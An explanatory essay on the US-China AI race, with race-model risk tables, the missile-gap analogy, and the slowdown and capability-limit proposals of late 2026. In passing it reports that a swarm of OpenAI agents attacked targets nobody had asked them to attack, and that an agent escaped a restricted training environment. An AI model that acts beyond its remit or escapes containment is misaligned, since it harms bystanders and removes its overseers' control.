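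The strangest result is that better knowledge of the gap can increase the danger. These are the chances of disaster from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, for two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities drawn at random from a range:

| Range of capabilities | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0 to 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

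A team that doesn't know where it or its rival stands expects only a small average benefit from cutting safety. When both teams know the race is nearly level, each also knows that a tiny cut could decide it. If this were the only effect of knowing the gap, governments might be safer without CAISI's measurements of it.

It isn't, because several assumptions don't hold for real states. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, identify two of them:

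- **The smallest advantage guarantees victory.** Real research involves luck, so cutting safety slightly buys only a slightly better chance of winning. When Emery and colleagues included luck, public knowledge was often safer than private knowledge, because countries that learned they were far apart competed less.
- **Only the winner can cause a disaster.** A country in second place can also lose control of an AI system. The more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, partly because each side relies on the other to be careful.

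The model also has a single finish line and treats each country as one team. The United States has several frontier developers that are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI may influence its precautions more than its lead over Moonshot does. In the model, with public capabilities between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five. A longer American lead over China wouldn't remove the pressure from competition among American developers.

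Nobody can convert four months into a value of Δ, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The model still gives good reason to ask what a country will do with a lead, as well as how it can get one.

### Spending the lead on safety

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that developers slow down so safety work can keep up. He had become worried about AI systems that help build their successors, and about an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

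Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. But Amodei also says that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Recent estimates put the lead at two to six months, depending on the task, so the United States can't gain a year or two from its lead alone. It would also have to slow China down or reach an agreement with it.

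Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* is more optimistic, estimating that America has ten times as much compute as China and that this gives it a lead of one to two years. A lead that long would leave plenty of time for precautions. Measured lags between American and Chinese models are much shorter, however, and a developer can use only its actual lead for precautions.

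Lifland thinks even two years would be too short. In his view, making the risk very small requires many years of slower progress, because researchers aren't close to knowing how to align superintelligent AI. If he is right, no realistic American lead is long enough.

### Negotiating limits

The precipice model can be used to argue for an agreement. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, racing gives the leader an expected payoff of 0.2 and the follower 0.1. If both countries took full precautions, the leader would still win, but the payoffs would rise fivefold, to 1 and 0.5.

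The same numbers show why an agreement needs verification. If the leader takes full precautions, the follower can secretly lower its own safety to just under 0.9 and win, which gives it about 0.9 instead of the 0.5 it would get by keeping its promise. In practice, each government would have to know what the other's data centres were doing, and neither has agreed to such inspections.

In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin called the belief that China won't slow down if America does "complete BS". His dismissal seems too confident. Little in China's public behaviour suggests a sprint to superintelligence, but commercial rivalry among Chinese companies would presumably continue even if American companies slowed down.

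The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, made a more cautious case before the September 2026 dialogue. It expected no treaty but wanted the two governments to hold talks, which do little harm even if they fail, about losing control of AI systems and moderating the speed of development.

A bigger disagreement is over the order of events. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. Anthropic also thinks negotiations work best from a large lead. Lifland would pause first, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. He would resume development only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

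Both views depend on how Chinese leaders would interpret American behaviour. A large lead could persuade them to accept limits or convince them that limits are a trick to keep them behind. A pause could look like good faith or like an opportunity. Outsiders can't tell which of these would happen, but a pause with a time limit seems easier to reverse than a two-year lead built on chip controls.

### The missile gap

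Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* argues that talk of a race can create one. If American leaders say that China is rushing towards superintelligence, American companies get money and freedom to rush. Chinese leaders see this and start a programme they might not otherwise have wanted, which makes the original claim look correct. In Richardson's equations, each country would be reacting to its estimate of the other's arms, which can be much higher than the true level.

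The Cold War "missile gap" is a good test case. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence projected that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed gap in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had led analysts to lower the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four, and the United States already had several times as many.

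The false estimate helped to justify a build-up that continued after better information had corrected it. The Kennedy administration knew by 1961 that the missile gap favoured the United States, but it went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for Soviet weakness.

Khrushchev was partly to blame for the false belief in a missile gap, because he had boasted about missiles he didn't have. Chinese companies have a similar incentive to present their models as equal to the best American ones. But nobody could count Soviet missiles in 1958, whereas anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it, so claims about the gap between models are much less likely to be false. Any false belief would concern China's intentions, which are as hard to observe now as Soviet missiles were then.

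Underestimating a rival can also be harmful, as in the US-Soviet arms race. In 1965 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that the Soviet Union had decided it had lost the competition in numbers and wasn't seeking to continue it. By about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Policymakers should probably keep checking for both overestimates and underestimates, and prefer policies that would still make sense if the current estimate were wrong.

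### Who benefits from each estimate

American developers who want fewer rules or more public money can cite a narrow American lead in AI. Nvidia can cite it to argue that export controls have failed, and Chinese companies can use it to attract customers. A wide lead helps those who want to show that the controls work or that the United States can slow down without falling behind.

Anthropic's argument requires the American lead to be small enough to justify tighter controls but large enough for American companies to slow down safely. These requirements are compatible because Anthropic thinks controls would lengthen the lead, but they also let the company use almost any estimate of the lead to support its position.

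Anthropic also has commercial interests at stake. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that when Amodei called for slower development, his company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slows everyone equally protects whoever is ahead. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal within a day, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had opposed slowing down two days before it appeared. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since it sells more chips if development is fast.

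Interests like these are a reason to check an estimate, not to reject it. Anthropic also delayed its own model, which cost it something.

### The proposals of late 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later models. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier developers to do the same, with an initial wait of 60 to 90 days.

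Lifland and colleagues estimated what these measures would do. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The figure is so small partly because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the company can start the delayed run with better methods. Waiting periods have a larger effect, because they slow the feedback loop in which AI improves AI:

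| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from wide distributions, and they assume that developers apply the rule throughout the period of rapid improvement. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption.

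OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which is based on the prediction error that developers reduce in pretraining:

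perplexity = e^(average of −ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower score. The measure is simple, but it could miss a lot of progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro got much better at command-line work through post-training alone, and that change might barely affect its score on a test of how well it predicts ordinary text. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

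The standard objection is the title of Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Each proposal has a different answer to it:

- **Anthropic** would combine slower development with tighter controls. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and wants talks with China without any loosening of the controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that he supports three bills on chips and considers the American advantage large enough for reasonable precautions.
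- **OpenAI** wants shared rules so that careful developers don't fall behind. According to Constantin, the company stopped training and testing its strongest models for a while in September because an agent had escaped from a restricted training environment, and it says that the pause cost it ground against competitors. But shared rules answer the objection only if Chinese developers also follow them.
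- **The AI Futures Project** accepts that China could catch up, and for that reason treats an agreement with Beijing as necessary.

The objection is weak against Anthropic's training delay. If Lifland's estimate is right, the delay uses up two or three days of a lead that is probably at least two months. The objection is much stronger against a waiting period of 60 to 90 days that applied only to American companies, because that could postpone automated AI research by about two months, as long as the shortest recent estimates of the whole lead.

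However, this comparison assumes that Chinese progress would continue at the same speed without new American models to follow. To the extent that Chinese developers copy American methods, distil American models or learn from them which ideas work, slower American progress would slow them down too, and a two-month American delay would shorten the lead by less than two months. If most Chinese progress now comes from Chinese developers' own research, as the evidence from K3.1 Pro suggests it might, the delay would shorten the lead by nearly the full two months.
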